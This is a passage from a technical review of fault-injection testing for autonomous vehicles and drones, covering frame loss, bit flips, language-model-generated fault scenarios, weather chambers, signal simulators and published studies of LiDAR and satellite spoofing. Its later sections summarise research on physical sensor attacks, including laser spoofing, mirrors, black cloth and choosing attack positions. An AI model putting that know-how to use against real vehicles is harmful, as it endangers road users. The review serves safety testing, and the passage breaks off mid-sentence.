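The pattern of the losses also matters, and a percentage does not describe it. At ten images a second, losing 10 percent means losing one image a second on average. If the losses are independent, most gaps last 0.2 seconds from one good image to the next, and a run of 15 lost images, like the delivery van's 1.5-second gap, would practically never occur. A loose plug could easily cause such a run while the average loss over the whole journey stayed below 1 percent. A tester who wants to know how the van would cope with a long gap should set the gap's length directly.

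Yuan and Kurdahi report that on the same rig, the end-to-end system PilotNet completed 98.39 percent of the sharp bends with 1 percent of frames lost and 84.60 percent with 10 percent lost. They did not test it on overtaking because it was designed to keep a car in its lane.

### Bit flips in the processor and graphics chip

A bit flip changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, and its effect depends on which bit it hits. If a steering command of 0.5 is stored in the usual 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the lowest bit changes it by about 0.00000006. Flipping the sign bit turns it into −0.5, which steers the car the other way. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent produces a 39-digit number, which a limiter in the software might reduce to the maximum steering angle.

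ADDT injects faults with two existing tools, LLFI for the processor and NVBitFI for the graphics chip. NVIDIA developed NVBitFI partly because some older tools had to recompile a program's source code, which testers may not have. Each fault has a location and a value. The tools change values in the running program without physically disturbing the chip, and the driving software continues its calculations with the wrong numbers.

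Faults in the control programs did the most harm. In the sharp bend, the success rate was 90.67 percent with one control fault and 66.90 percent with five. Faults in perception generally did less harm. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the planner and controller, which may correct or mask a perception error before it reaches the steering and brakes, while a control error reaches them almost directly. Neural networks also tolerate some wrong values because many numbers contribute to each result, whereas a controller uses only a few numbers, nearly all of which matter.

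This result is surprising because the controller replaces its command every 10 milliseconds, while perception has to wait 100 milliseconds for a new image. One possible explanation is that PID controllers, the type used on this rig, normally keep a running sum of past errors, so a bit flip in that sum could affect many later commands. Yu and colleagues did not separate such lasting errors from brief ones, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

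Perception faults can still cause crashes. In one overtaking run, bit flips removed the vehicle ahead from the detected objects for three frames of the published sequence. The planner treated the space as free, and the car crashed in the next frame shown. Planning faults were also more harmful during overtaking than in the other manoeuvres, because the car has to decide quickly when to change lanes.

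Testers on the ADDT rig aimed the faults at particular programs, so these success rates need not contradict the 5,000 random injections by Jha and colleagues, which caused no safety hazards. The 66.90 percent rate therefore applies to a drive in which five bits have already flipped in the control software, and does not measure how often that happens.

The choice of which bits to flip makes a large difference in neural networks too. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, flipped pairs of bits in the network of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They used pairs because common error-correcting memory repairs single flips. There are over 53 billion possible pairs. Randomly chosen pairs led to lane departures in 1 percent of simulated drives, the same rate as with no fault. Pairs that a search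 had selected for their effect on the car's path led to lane departures in 68 percent of drives, even when the flips came at random times.

Real hardware faults often do more than flip a single bit. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the individual logic gates of an NVIDIA data-centre chip, which took more than three million hours of simulator time. When the chip produced wrong results without raising an alarm, about half of the wrong values were zero. Of the values with flipped bits, fewer than 40 percent had only one. The errors also appeared at regular intervals in memory, because the chip processes data in groups. An injector that flips one random bit would not reproduce most of these patterns.

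Their study covers permanent defects in a data-centre chip, and brief faults in a car's computer may look different. Tung and colleagues accept that testers can represent brief faults as flipped bits in memory. Exposing a chip to a radiation beam is more realistic, but according to *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025), it shows little about how an error spreads because engineers can observe only a few signals inside the chip.

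### Fault scenarios written by a language model

For each of these tests, somebody has to write a scenario in which the fault occurs at a useful moment. Yuan and Kurdahi's FaultGene uses a language model to do this. Its input is an ordinary driving scenario, written as a short program in the traffic-scene language Scenic, and a description of the fault's type, start time and severity. FaultGene writes a new version of the scenario that includes the fault and keeps the same road, vehicles and manoeuvre.

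To train the model, Yuan and Kurdahi first had it generate candidate programs, which they ran on the rig. Each candidate had to compile, run to the end and pass two further checks. In the first check, another model scored a video of the run on features such as the type of road or a car cutting in. The candidate failed if any score differed too much from that of a run prepared by hand. The second check looked for signs that the fault had affected the drive, such as a near-collision or an interrupted manoeuvre. It rejected runs in which the traffic locked up, the test ended early or the fault never started.

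When a candidate failed, the model received a description of the problem and tried again. Yuan and Kurdahi then trained the model further on corrected programs for 600 combinations of scenario and fault. The finished generator writes each test in one attempt, without a hand-made reference.

They evaluated it on 200 other combinations and compared it with a language model that writes the program in one attempt without the extra training.

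| System and generator | Compiled | Ran successfully, of those compiled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, one-shot | 68% | 81% | 55% |
| Modular, FaultGene | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| End-to-end, one-shot | 71% | 74% | 53% |
| End-to-end, FaultGene | 94% | 90% | 85% |

The last column multiplies the two before it. FaultGene clearly produces more usable tests, although about one in ten still fails on the modular system. Retrying the one-shot model might close much of the gap, since a computer can detect a program that doesn't compile or run. If each attempt had an independent 55 percent chance of success, three attempts would produce a working test 91 percent of the time. But retrying would not ensure that the test matched the request. On the modular system, FaultGene's runs scored 0.89 out of 1 for how closely they matched the hand-made ones, compared with 0.45 for the one-shot model. The video-scoring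 method that produced these scores also guided FaultGene's training, so the result needs to be checked by people or a different tool.

A candidate test fails the second check if the driving system copes well with the fault, because no near-collision occurs. The feedback may then be to use a stronger fault or a different start time. This helps find weaknesses, but it favours tests in which the system does badly, so failure rates from these tests cannot show how well the system tolerates an ordinary fault.

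The generated tests reproduced the main pattern from ADDT. In both, overtaking was the most sensitive to lost frames, and control faults were the most harmful bit flips. The exact rates differed. For example, with 10 percent of frames lost, overtaking succeeded in 62.33 percent of the generated tests and 54.58 percent of the original ones. Yuan and Kurdahi aimed for the same pattern and did not expect equal values.

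In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch (2025) gave language models the narrower task of reading a written safety requirement and choosing which of five sensors to inject faults in. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 97.5 percent. F1 penalizes both missed and wrongly chosen sensors. The team then injected faults into the messages of a test rig with a real vehicle control unit, a steering wheel and pedals.

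An engineer still chose when each fault began, and the timing affected the result. When readings from the accelerator pedal were delayed, the system kept the engine speed stable during the first 120 seconds of the drive, but the same fault caused unacceptable deviations between 175 and 375 seconds.

### What a campaign costs

Yuan and Kurdahi estimate the time for a campaign with R runs and K types of fault. Each run takes 2 minutes to set up and 10 minutes to execute, or 0.2 hours in total. They assume that an engineer needs 12 hours to prepare the scenarios for one fault type, and that FaultGene needs 10 minutes, or one-sixth of an hour. The total times in hours are:

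- by hand: 0.2R + 12K
- with FaultGene: 0.2R + K/6

Preparing 1,000 runs with 20 fault types takes 240 hours by hand and 3.33 hours with FaultGene, which is 72 times faster. The runs take 200 hours either way, so the whole campaign drops from 440 hours to 203.33 hours, a little less than half the original time.

The saving is always about 237 hours for 20 fault types, however many runs follow. Applying the formulas to other campaigns shows how much this matters:

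| Runs, with 20 fault types | By hand | With FaultGene | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 260 h | 23 h | 91% |
| 1,000 | 440 h | 203 h | 54% |
| 10,000 | 2,240 h | 2,003 h | 11% |

The frame-drop campaign, with 240 runs for each combination of three manoeuvres and four drop rates, would total 2,880 runs, or 576 hours on one rig. Preparing that single fault type automatically would save less than 12 hours, about 2 percent. A second rig would halve the running time, and Yuan and Kurdahi put the hardware cost below $5,000.

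The 12 hours and the other times in the formulas are assumptions. The estimate also leaves out the work of building FaultGene, including the hand-made reference runs, and the time for checking the generated tests. Running each of the 600 training combinations once would take 120 hours at the same rate. If an engineer spent one hour checking the tests for each fault type, preparation would be about 10 times faster instead of 72, and the campaign would take 223 hours.

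Yu and colleagues estimate that their rig is about 90 times more time-efficient than road testing for the same money. This estimate also depends on the assumptions that a test vehicle costs ten times as much as the rig, that it runs eight hours a day while the rig runs 24, and that setting up a real scenario takes three times as long as the test itself.

### What remains simulated

Using the real computer makes onboard delays realistic, but the workstation running the simulator can add other delays. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) describes a CARLA-based rig in which brief slowdowns of the simulation change the timing between real messages and the virtual world. Two runs of the same test can therefore differ. When a command arrives late, testers need timestamps from both machines to tell whether the onboard computer or the simulator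 caused the delay. Running the simulator in synchronous mode would remove the irregular timing but also hide the onboard computer's delays.

FaultGene does not yet search for such timing problems. Yuan and Kurdahi measure timing only after the model has written a test, and plan to include it in the feedback later. The board may also differ from the computer in a finished vehicle, which would run other programs and might slow down in a hot enclosure.

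The car's movement, the road and the other drivers are still simulated. If the simulated tyres grip too well, a late steering command may look harmless when a real car would skid. The camera images reach the board over Ethernet as finished pictures, so the test has no lens, image sensor or camera cable that could fail. To include those parts, testers have to expose a real sensor to physical light, water or radio signals.

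## Exposing real sensors to fog, rain, glare and artificial signals

In a physical test rig, engineers expose a real sensor to real droplets, lamps or radio waves. The disturbance then passes through every part of the sensor, including parts that nobody knows how to model, but the engineers lose some control over it. In most of these rigs the vehicle also stands still, so the test runs in open loop.

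### Fog chambers

Cerema, a French public agency, has run a fog tunnel in Clermont-Ferrand since the 1980s, at first to check roadside visibility sensors. In *A review of Cerema PAVIN fog & rain platform*, Liandrat, Duthon and colleagues describe a tunnel 30 metres long, 5.5 metres wide and 2.2 metres high, with room for cars, pedestrians and road signs. A transmissometer tracks the fog's density by shining a beam over a known distance and measuring how much light arrives. If half the light survives a 10-metre path, visibility is about 43 metres, where visibility is defined as the distance at which 5 percent of the light remains. The control system can hold visibility within 10 percent of a chosen value between 10 and 200 metres by adding small amounts of fog.

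Droplet size also affects how much fog weakens each wavelength of light. Two fogs that look equally thick to a person can therefore weaken an infrared LiDAR pulse by different amounts. PAVIN can produce droplets with a mean diameter of 2 or 6 micrometres, according to *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019). The smaller ones imitate the fog that forms inland on cold nights, and the larger ones imitate sea fog.

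Few places can produce weather on demand around a whole road scene. In *WP3 State of the Art and Inventory of the Existing Situation*, Régnier, Kalouguine and colleagues found seven in the world open to outside users. The table gives their figures for five of them. The PAVIN figures date from before Cerema rebuilt it.

| Facility | Area with weather | Visibility in fog | Rain rate |
|---|---|---|---|
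| PAVIN, France | 5 × 30 m | 10 to 1,000 m | 20 to 180 mm/h |
| CARISSMA, Germany | 4 × 50 m | 20 to 200 m | 16 to 98 mm/h |
| JARI, Japan | 15 × 100 m | 10 to 80 m | 30, 50 or 80 mm/h |
| DENSO, Japan | 10 × 50 m | no fog | 4 to 50 mm/h |
| Virginia Smart Roads, US (outdoors) | 5 × 800 m | 3 to 90 m | 2 to 63 mm/h |

In the test hall at CARISSMA, a research centre in Ingolstadt, most artificial fog droplets measure less than 1 micrometre, while most natural ones measure 3 to 6. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024), a study of radar and LiDAR in the same hall, argues that reproducible weather matters more than this difference. That is reasonable for testing whether a software update has made one sensor better or worse. It is less convincing for comparing two sensors with different wavelengths, since the small droplets may favour one of them. It also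 gives engineers little help in deciding at what visibility a vehicle should slow down on a real road.

### A hundred pedestrians in the tunnel

*Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin* examines how repeatable such a test is. A camera recorded 100 people in the PAVIN tunnel, some carrying objects such as a large box or an open umbrella, and the YOLOv3 object detector searched the images for pedestrians. It was scored on a strict measure that also requires it to outline each person accurately, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.65 in clear air, 0.56 at a visibility of 23 metres and 0.08 at 10 metres.

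Visibility in the fog drifted slightly around the 23-metre setting. The score was 0.50 when visibility was between 19 and 21 metres, and 0.64 when it was between 24 and 26 metres. That change was larger than the average difference between clear air and fog, though some of it may have come from the people who happened to be in the tunnel at the time. The study considers the effect small, because the score stayed within about 9 percent of its value at 23 metres for three-quarters of the images, and it regards the chamber as suitable for certification tests. A laboratory that relied on the setting alone could still report a misleading score, so laboratories should store the measured visibility with each image.

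The choice of people mattered more than the number of pictures. In fog, the scores for random pairs of pedestrians typically differed by 30 percent from the score for all 100. With 15 people, the difference fell below 10 percent. One image per second was enough, because more images of the same person added little. According to the study, the main braking tests for new cars use a single standard dummy.

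### Artificial rain

A rain rate of 1 mm/h means that one litre of water falls on each square metre in an hour. *Test Sites*, a guide to a European set of weather recordings, explains that PAVIN's operators calculate the rate by dividing the pump's flow by the floor area. Instruments on the ground give different values. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements in which a setting of 50 mm/h produced an average of 39 mm/h at PAVIN, about a quarter more than the 31 mm/h on CARISSMA's outdoor track.

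The rain also varies within a facility. Xia and colleagues measured it at 45 points in a 2.4 by 7.2 metre area, under one setting labelled "drizzle". The average along six parallel paths through this area ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h. Five of the six paths exceeded 7.5 mm/h, the threshold for heavy rain in a French road standard. Xia and colleagues recommend describing the rain along the path that the test uses, with its uncertainty. They give 11.5 ± 0.3 mm/h for one of the steadier paths.

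Their facility also produced too many small, slow drops. The rain rate measures the water reaching the ground, but a LiDAR pulse hits drops in the air. If drops of the same size fall at half their natural speed, the air holds twice as many at the same rain rate, so the pulse hits more of them. According to Liandrat and colleagues, PAVIN's old ceiling was much too low for realistic rain because drops need height to pick up speed. They planned a new building 50 metres long, 7 metres wide and 6 metres high, with nozzles at about 5.5 metres. Cerema scheduled its opening for October 2024.

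Nozzles can create patterns that natural rain does not have. In the tests for *LIBRE* (2020), a set of LiDAR recordings partly made in the JARI hall, most sensors registered the sprinkler water as vertical pillars. A vehicle might brake for such a pillar, and the test would reveal a weakness that matters only under sprinklers. In another experiment, which Xia and colleagues review, a LiDAR received fewer points from a target as the rain increased, but the number partly recovered at the heaviest setting, 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the size and spread of the drops.

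In *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, Fadl, Schön and colleagues used CARISSMA's hall to test two newer detectors, YOLO11 and DETR. They placed a pedestrian dummy 5 to 50 metres from a parked vehicle with cameras and LiDARs. They recorded at five rain rates between 20 and 100 mm/h. They also filled the hall with fog until visibility fell to about 8 metres, then recorded for about ten minutes while it cleared. The table gives each detector's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the camera image showed a person. Detections with a confidence below 0.5 did not count.

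| Condition | Distance to dummy | YOLO11 | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50 m | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 40 m | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 50 m | missed | 0.83 |
| Rain, 100 mm/h | 40 m | missed | 0.87 |
| Fog, visibility 100 m | 20 m | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Fog, visibility 10 m | 10 m | 0.83 | 0.98 |

DETR still detected the dummy in heavy rain when YOLO11 did not. The size of the gap between their confidence scores is less informative, because confidence scores don't measure accuracy and the two detectors' scores may not be comparable. Each rain score comes from only 20 nearly identical images of one motionless dummy, so it is effectively a single trial. The PAVIN results for pairs of pedestrians suggest that another dummy in different clothes could have produced quite different scores.

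Fadl and colleagues also found that visibility fluctuated as the fog touched the cold floor and walls. They recommend at least 30 seconds of images for each fog condition.

### Water on the sensor window

Rain and fog also wet the sensor's window and the objects in front of it. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) studied this outdoors. From January 2022 to March 2024, the team aimed radars, LiDARs and cameras at fixed targets up to 250 metres away in natural weather, while instruments around the site recorded the rain and fog.

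On one October day, a downpour of more than 100 mm/h with some hail cut the radar echo from a target 175 metres away by 20 dB, to a hundredth of its strength. Over that day, each additional millimetre of rain per hour weakened the echo by about 0.16 dB. Later the same day, in rain below 7 mm/h, drops on the camera's window sometimes blurred the picture more than the heavier morning rain had. A simulator that draws falling rain according to the rain rate would have shown more blur in the morning.

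Fog droplets in the air hardly weaken the signal of a 77 GHz radar, because its wavelength of about 4 millimetres is at least a hundred times their diameter. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, therefore leaves its radar data unchanged in fog. But the radar echoes that Smith and colleagues measured grew weaker through a foggy night, which they attribute to water collecting on the sensor and the targets. The same effect may have contributed to the poor radar scores in the fog recordings from Beijing.

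However, testers cannot repeat the same natural storm. The site had 206 hours with visibility below one kilometre, but only a few fogs occurred when the light was suitable and the sensors were working. Even with five instruments measuring the raindrops, the rain rate was uncertain by up to about 20 mm/h in the downpour.

A laboratory can reproduce a wet sensor cover more easily than a storm. Testers can spray a weighed amount of water or muddy water onto the cover, or freeze a film of water on it in a cold chamber. They can then photograph the pattern, measure how much light still passes through, and time how long a heater or wiper takes to restore detection. Testers can easily repeat the amount but not the pattern, since a gram of mud can form a thin haze or one opaque blob. A pattern printed on transparent film is exactly repeatable, but it doesn't run, dry or smear like water or mud.

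### Glare, heat and vibration

A lamp can replace the sun in glare tests. In the JARI hall, *LIBRE* tested LiDAR by driving towards a light source that gave up to 200,000 lux at the sensor from 40 metres away. The test took place straight after the rain, so the wet surroundings also reflected the light, as a road might when the sun comes out after a shower. A tester can closely repeat the lamp's position and brightness. But lux measures brightness to the human eye and excludes the infrared light that a LiDAR uses, so two lamps with the same lux value may disturb it differently. Part of PAVIN's old tunnel is a greenhouse with a removable cover, which lets in the full spectrum of real sunlight, but that light changes with the clouds and the time of day.

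Durability chambers are much smaller. The ones Régnier and colleagues describe heat, cool and spray a vehicle with salt water but have no room for a road scene. Salt and humidity can corrode a sensor's seals and let moisture in, one of the causes Possenti and colleagues list. Engineers often use these chambers to test whether a part survives. For fault injection, they also need to record the sensor's output during the test, because a camera that drifts out of focus at 70°C may be sharp again once it has cooled.

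On a vibration bench, a motorised table shakes the sensor at chosen frequencies while the sensor observes a fixed target. If the shaking turns the sensor by 0.1 degrees, a target 100 metres away appears to move 17 centimetres. Testers can mount a drone's gyroscope on a turntable inside a temperature chamber. The turntable rotates at a known rate, and the difference between that rate and the reading is the gyroscope's error at that temperature. Testers can then inject the measured error into a simulated flight instead of guessing one.

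Both kinds of bench reproduce their settings well, but the sensor may change between runs. Each cycle can loosen a screw or age a seal. A reference measurement before and after every run shows whether the sensor has recovered or the test has damaged it. Some tests, such as cracking a lens, can't be repeated on the same part.

### Simulators for radar and satellite signals

A radar target simulator makes a real radar detect objects that are not there. It receives the radar's signal, delays it, shifts its frequency and sends it back. The delay sets the apparent distance R, because the signal has to travel there and back at the speed of light c:

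delay = 2R/c

For a car 50 metres ahead, the delay is 333 nanoseconds. The frequency shift sets the apparent speed v at which the object approaches:

shift = 2vf/c

A car approaching a 77 GHz radar at 10 metres per second shifts the signal's frequency by about 5,100 hertz. The strength of the returned signal determines how large the object seems.

If a driving simulator updates these values as the virtual van moves, the real radar can take part in a closed-loop test. A simulated car ahead can then brake hard a hundred times, with nearly the same echo each time. The tester can also make the echo fade or add a false one at twice the distance. The echo is simplified, because a real car reflects from many points and a simple simulator returns a few echoes from the directions of its antennas. The simulator's electronics also delay the signal. A delay of 20 nanoseconds adds 3 metres to the apparent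 distance, so the simulator can't show an object closer than that. Absorbent foam around the bench keeps echoes from the walls out of the test.

A satellite-signal simulator similarly calculates the signal that each satellite would send to a vehicle at a chosen place and time, and feeds the combined signal into a real receiver, usually by cable. The receiver works out its position from the signals' travel times. A signal that arrives 100 nanoseconds late makes its satellite seem 30 metres farther away. Delaying every signal by the same amount would not shift the position, because the receiver treats a common delay as an error in its own clock. To imitate reflections from a tall building, the tester therefore delays only the signals that would bounce off it. To imitate a tunnel, the tester fades out all the signals.

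Such a test can produce the false positions that PX4's `wrong` command cannot. It is also among the most repeatable physical tests, because the same file produces the same signals every time. Sending the signals through a cable bypasses the antenna and any interference it would pick up. Testers who want to include the antenna have to transmit inside a shielded room, because the signals could otherwise mislead other receivers nearby.

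The machine's other sensors have to register the same motion as the false satellite signals. If a drone sits on a bench while the signals simulate a flight at 10 metres per second, its accelerometers never register the take-off, and the filter may reject the satellite data. The drone would then appear to resist a false position, although the filter rejected the data only because the drone was stationary. To avoid this, the tester has to supply matching inertial data or move the drone.

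### Weather on test tracks

On a test track, a vehicle can drive through the rain and brake. The DigiTrans track in Austria has had an outdoor rain plant since October 2022. Campbell Scientific, which supplied weather instruments for the track, says the plant is 100 metres long, 6 metres wide and 10 metres high, with three rain intensities between 10 and 100 mm/h. Outdoor plants allow higher speeds than chambers and let the drops fall from higher up, but tests there are harder to repeat because wind blows the rain and fog about. The Virginia track can produce fog only when the air is cool and still, and Régnier and colleagues found no data on how evenly its rain falls.

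The water supply can also limit the test. CARISSMA's outdoor track has 20 sprinklers. According to *Rain Validation*, the track's operators wet 112 metres for rain of 10 mm/h, 56 metres for 25 mm/h and 28 metres for 50 mm/h. At the track's top speed of 100 km/h, a car crosses the shortest strip in one second.

A shorter strip also affects tests with a parked vehicle. One target on this track stood 109 metres from the sensors. If the rain begins at the sensors, the signal crosses about 109 metres of light rain or 28 metres of heavy rain on its way to that target. The signal loss grows roughly with the rain rate multiplied by the distance. At the measured rates, that product is about 950 for the light rain (8.7 mm/h) and 870 for the heavy rain (31.2 mm/h). The heavy test would therefore weaken the signal from the far target no more than the light test, although it would weaken the signal from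 a target 27 metres away more.

Chambers have the same problem with distance. Researchers can't use the old PAVIN tunnel to test whether a LiDAR detects a car 100 metres away in moderate fog, and a hall's walls may also affect radar. Neither kind of site can produce every condition. Fadl and colleagues note that CARISSMA's hall has no wind or dust, and the two outdoor tracks in the inventory by Régnier and colleagues can make snow only in very cold weather.

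### Danger and repetition

Close encounters are the hardest tests to stage. Régnier and colleagues describe tests in which an automated Renault Zoe collided with a mannequin, and in which engineers threw a large ball to stand in for another car. The engineers could repeat clear collisions and clear misses, but gave up on near misses because small differences in speed changed the outcome. A short sensor fault is most likely to matter in these near misses. Drone tests have similar problems. In one experiment from the same review, a real drone hit the gate it was supposed to fly through, damaging both.

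Driving slowly makes a track test safer but also easier for the vehicle. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a van that needs 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h needs less than 3 metres from 20 km/h. Passing the test at 20 km/h is therefore weak evidence that the van would pass at 50 km/h.

Physical rigs are the better choice when engineers are unsure how the sensor itself will respond to water, mud or ice on its window, how its exposure will change in fog and glare, or how much its readings will drift in a hot housing. They also suit radar and satellite receivers, whose inputs engineers can generate precisely on a bench. A simulator is safer for testing a camera that fails at speed near a pedestrian, a gyroscope that freezes in flight or a joint that locks beside a person, and it can run the hundreds of repetitions that rare outcomes require. Engineers can also combine the two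 by measuring in a chamber how long drops on a van's sensor window hide a pedestrian, then hiding a pedestrian in simulation for the same time while the van turns at full speed.

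## Reproducing deliberate manipulation of sensors

An attacker can choose when to act, so testers have to find the place and time at which a false signal does the most harm. They also have to limit the simulated attack to what a real attacker could do. A simulator can easily erase every LiDAR point, but a person at the roadside has limited equipment, has to keep it aimed at a moving van and may lose sight of the van within seconds.

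### The adversary as a set of test parameters

A threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker's knowledge, aims and abilities. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) analyses 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences. It describes each attack's effects by a few attributes, which a tester can turn into parameters.

| Attribute | What the tester decides |
|---|---|
| Precision | how closely the false signal matches the one the attacker intended |
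| Continuity | what share of frames it affects, and for how long |
| Intensity | how far the readings depart from ordinary sensor errors |
| Distance | how close to the vehicle the false or missing object is |
| Movement | whether the vehicle is moving, and whether the false signal changes over time |

Zhang and colleagues give an attack at most a medium rating for continuity if it works in fewer than 90 percent of frames. Even at 90 percent, an attack has only a 35 percent chance of affecting ten frames in a row if the frames are independent. The effect of a gap depends on the tracking software, which follows objects from one frame to the next. The software can help the attacker by keeping a false car on the object list through a few missed frames, but it can also keep a real pedestrian on the list after the detector has lost them.

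False LiDAR points are particularly hard to sustain. According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), the attacker needs precise aim, tight timing and continuous interaction with the sensor, which are difficult when the vehicle is moving. In an early experiment, reported in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers recorded the false points that a laser produced in a real sensor and replayed them to Baidu's Apollo. No false obstacle appeared, because the false points were far fewer and covered a much narrower angle than those from a real car seven metres ahead. A test should include such limits, because a simulator with an unlimited supply of false points could have given the opposite result.

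Simulated attacks can be based on measurements of what a real attacker can do. Fukunaga and Sugawara (2024) took this approach in *Random Spoofing Attack against LiDAR-Based Scan Matching SLAM*, using indoor and outdoor measurements. Physical tests are restricted by safety. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) limited their object-removal drives to 5 km/h. They worked at night on a closed private road, and people near the laser wore protective goggles.

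### Effects on cameras, LiDAR and positioning

Strong light or a laser can blind a camera, and a sticker or projected image can make a detector miss or misread a sign. To imitate blinding, an injector can brighten or blank part of the image for as long as an attacker could plausibly keep the light on the lens. Imitating a sticker takes more work because the rig has to redraw it for every new viewpoint. A pattern that fools the detector from one angle may fail as the vehicle approaches.

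A laser can add false points to a LiDAR scan or make real ones disappear by flooding the sensor with pulses that hide the real echoes. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the scan that results from such flooding as nearly random noise. An injector that only deletes points therefore doesn't reproduce this noise.

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, manipulated laser scans without electronics. They used ordinary mirrors, which can deflect laser pulses away from an object or return the echo of a different one. A traffic cone four metres in front of a parked car disappeared from the scan at every mirror angle they tried. In other tests, a phantom object appeared behind the mirror as the car approached.

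They measured where the phantoms appeared, how often, and with how many points. They then fitted formulas to these measurements and used them to add phantoms to CARLA. The simulated car braked hard, and the car behind ran into it. Finally, they returned to the real car, now driven by Autoware. When they used the largest mirror, Autoware classified the phantom as a vehicle with 74 percent confidence, and the car stopped.

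The simulated phantom is based on measurements, so it represents something a mirror can actually produce. The final check covers only the braking, at 8 km/h in dry weather, and not the rear-end collision. Yahia and colleagues also tested the car's driving decisions only with phantoms. Autoware marked the vanished cone's space as free, but they did not let the car drive into it.

A false satellite signal has to displace the genuine one. Zhang and colleagues describe a "carry-off" attack, in which the counterfeit signals gradually overpower the real ones and only then lead the receiver away. A bench simulator that sends only false signals skips this takeover. To include it, the tester has to feed both sets of signals into the receiver and vary their relative strength.

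The attacker can often control the false position only to within metres, and the vehicle's other sensors may outweigh it. One attack in the survey therefore waits for moments when the satellite position has the most influence on the combined estimate. Testers can find these moments only by running the whole localization system. *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) points out that earlier studies overlooked how the vehicle's motion affects satellite spoofing, so a result from a straight road may not hold in a bend.

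Sound can also shake a gyroscope or accelerometer at its resonant frequency and produce false readings, although the source has to be close and well aligned. Some drone autopilots carry several inertial units with different resonances, so a test rig that corrupts all of them equally simulates a stronger attack than a single tone could produce.

### SLAMSpoof in simulation and on a vehicle

Many vehicles locate themselves by scan matching, which compares each LiDAR scan with a stored map, as Autoware did in the earlier fault tests, or with earlier scans. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) tested whether a roadside laser could disturb this process. (SLAM stands for simultaneous localization and mapping.) They assumed that the victim follows a known route and locates itself by LiDAR alone, without inertial or satellite data, which makes the attack easier. The attacker knows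 the LiDAR model but not the localization software. For scale, a car touches the lane line after drifting 0.29 metres on a local road or 0.74 metres on a highway.

The effect of the attack depends heavily on where it takes place. Between buildings, the software can still match the walls that the laser doesn't reach. In an open area, most of the useful features may lie in one direction, and if the laser alters that part of the scan, the software has little left to match. Nagata and colleagues developed a score for this weakness and used it to choose the laser's position. In simulation, attacks that removed points from the scan caused an average error of 1.1 metres from 200 random positions and 14.1 metres from the positions their method chose, so a tester who placed the attacker at random would have underestimated the danger more than tenfold.

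They studied two effects, each covering 80 degrees of the scan. Injection adds a false wall, and removal replaces the real points with noise. For the physical test, they drove a ground vehicle past a laser device that could follow it from up to 50 metres away. The vehicle's LiDAR scanned in 32 layers, one above the other. The table shows the position error in metres for three localization programs. The simulated figures come from the most vulnerable places on the route.

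| Program | Removal, simulated | Injection, simulated | Removal, real | Injection, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.8 | 16.7 | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| A-LOAM | 2.6 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| hdl_localization | 3.8 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 |

Nagata and colleagues conclude that injection did more harm than removal in simulation, but less on the real vehicle. Localization software often has to handle missing features, for instance when a lorry hides a building, but a false wall gives it false features to match. The real device could fill only 8 to 10 of the 32 layers, so most of the wall was missing. The researchers think this was probably because the device was hard to synchronise with the sensor.

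The missing-layer explanation fits the KISS-ICP results best, where the injection error fell from 16.7 metres in simulation to 4.8 metres on the real vehicle, while the removal error hardly changed. With A-LOAM, injection did about as much harm in both settings, but removal did more than twice as much harm on the real vehicle as in simulation and so overtook injection. With hdl_localization, removal already did slightly more harm than injection in simulation.

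These comparisons are rough because the simulated errors for A-LOAM and hdl_localization varied widely between runs. The real figures also ignore errors along the direction of travel, since they give the distance to the nearest point on the undisturbed path. Repeating the simulation with a wall of only ten layers would show how much of the reversal is due to the missing layers.

The simulated error also depends on how the injector models removal. For KISS-ICP, it was 8.8 metres when the injector replaced the points with noise, but 1.3 metres when it only deleted them. A developer who tested only deletion might conclude that the software tolerates removal well.

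### D-SLAMSpoof and DisorientLiDAR

The false wall in the first study stayed at a fixed distance. A follow-up, *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), changed the wall's shape and moved it towards and away from the sensor, which disturbs scan matching even among buildings. An attack counted as successful if the position error reached 3 metres. In simulated attacks on recordings from a campus, the fixed wall succeeded 22.8 percent of the time and the moving one 87.2 percent.

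They then attacked a real 16-layer LiDAR indoors. The success rate was nearly 100 percent for all three localization programs. To measure it, the team recorded the sensor data during an attack, then ran the software 100 times on each recording with different random starting values. The programs therefore failed reliably on those recordings, but only more physical attacks could show how often the laser would succeed in another room or on another day.

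*DisorientLiDAR* used no laser at all. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DisorientLiDAR*, hid roadside features behind black cloth that absorbs the LiDAR's infrared light. They studied three neural networks that align pairs of scans, and chose the features on which each network relied most. They report a "highly consistent" effect across three settings:

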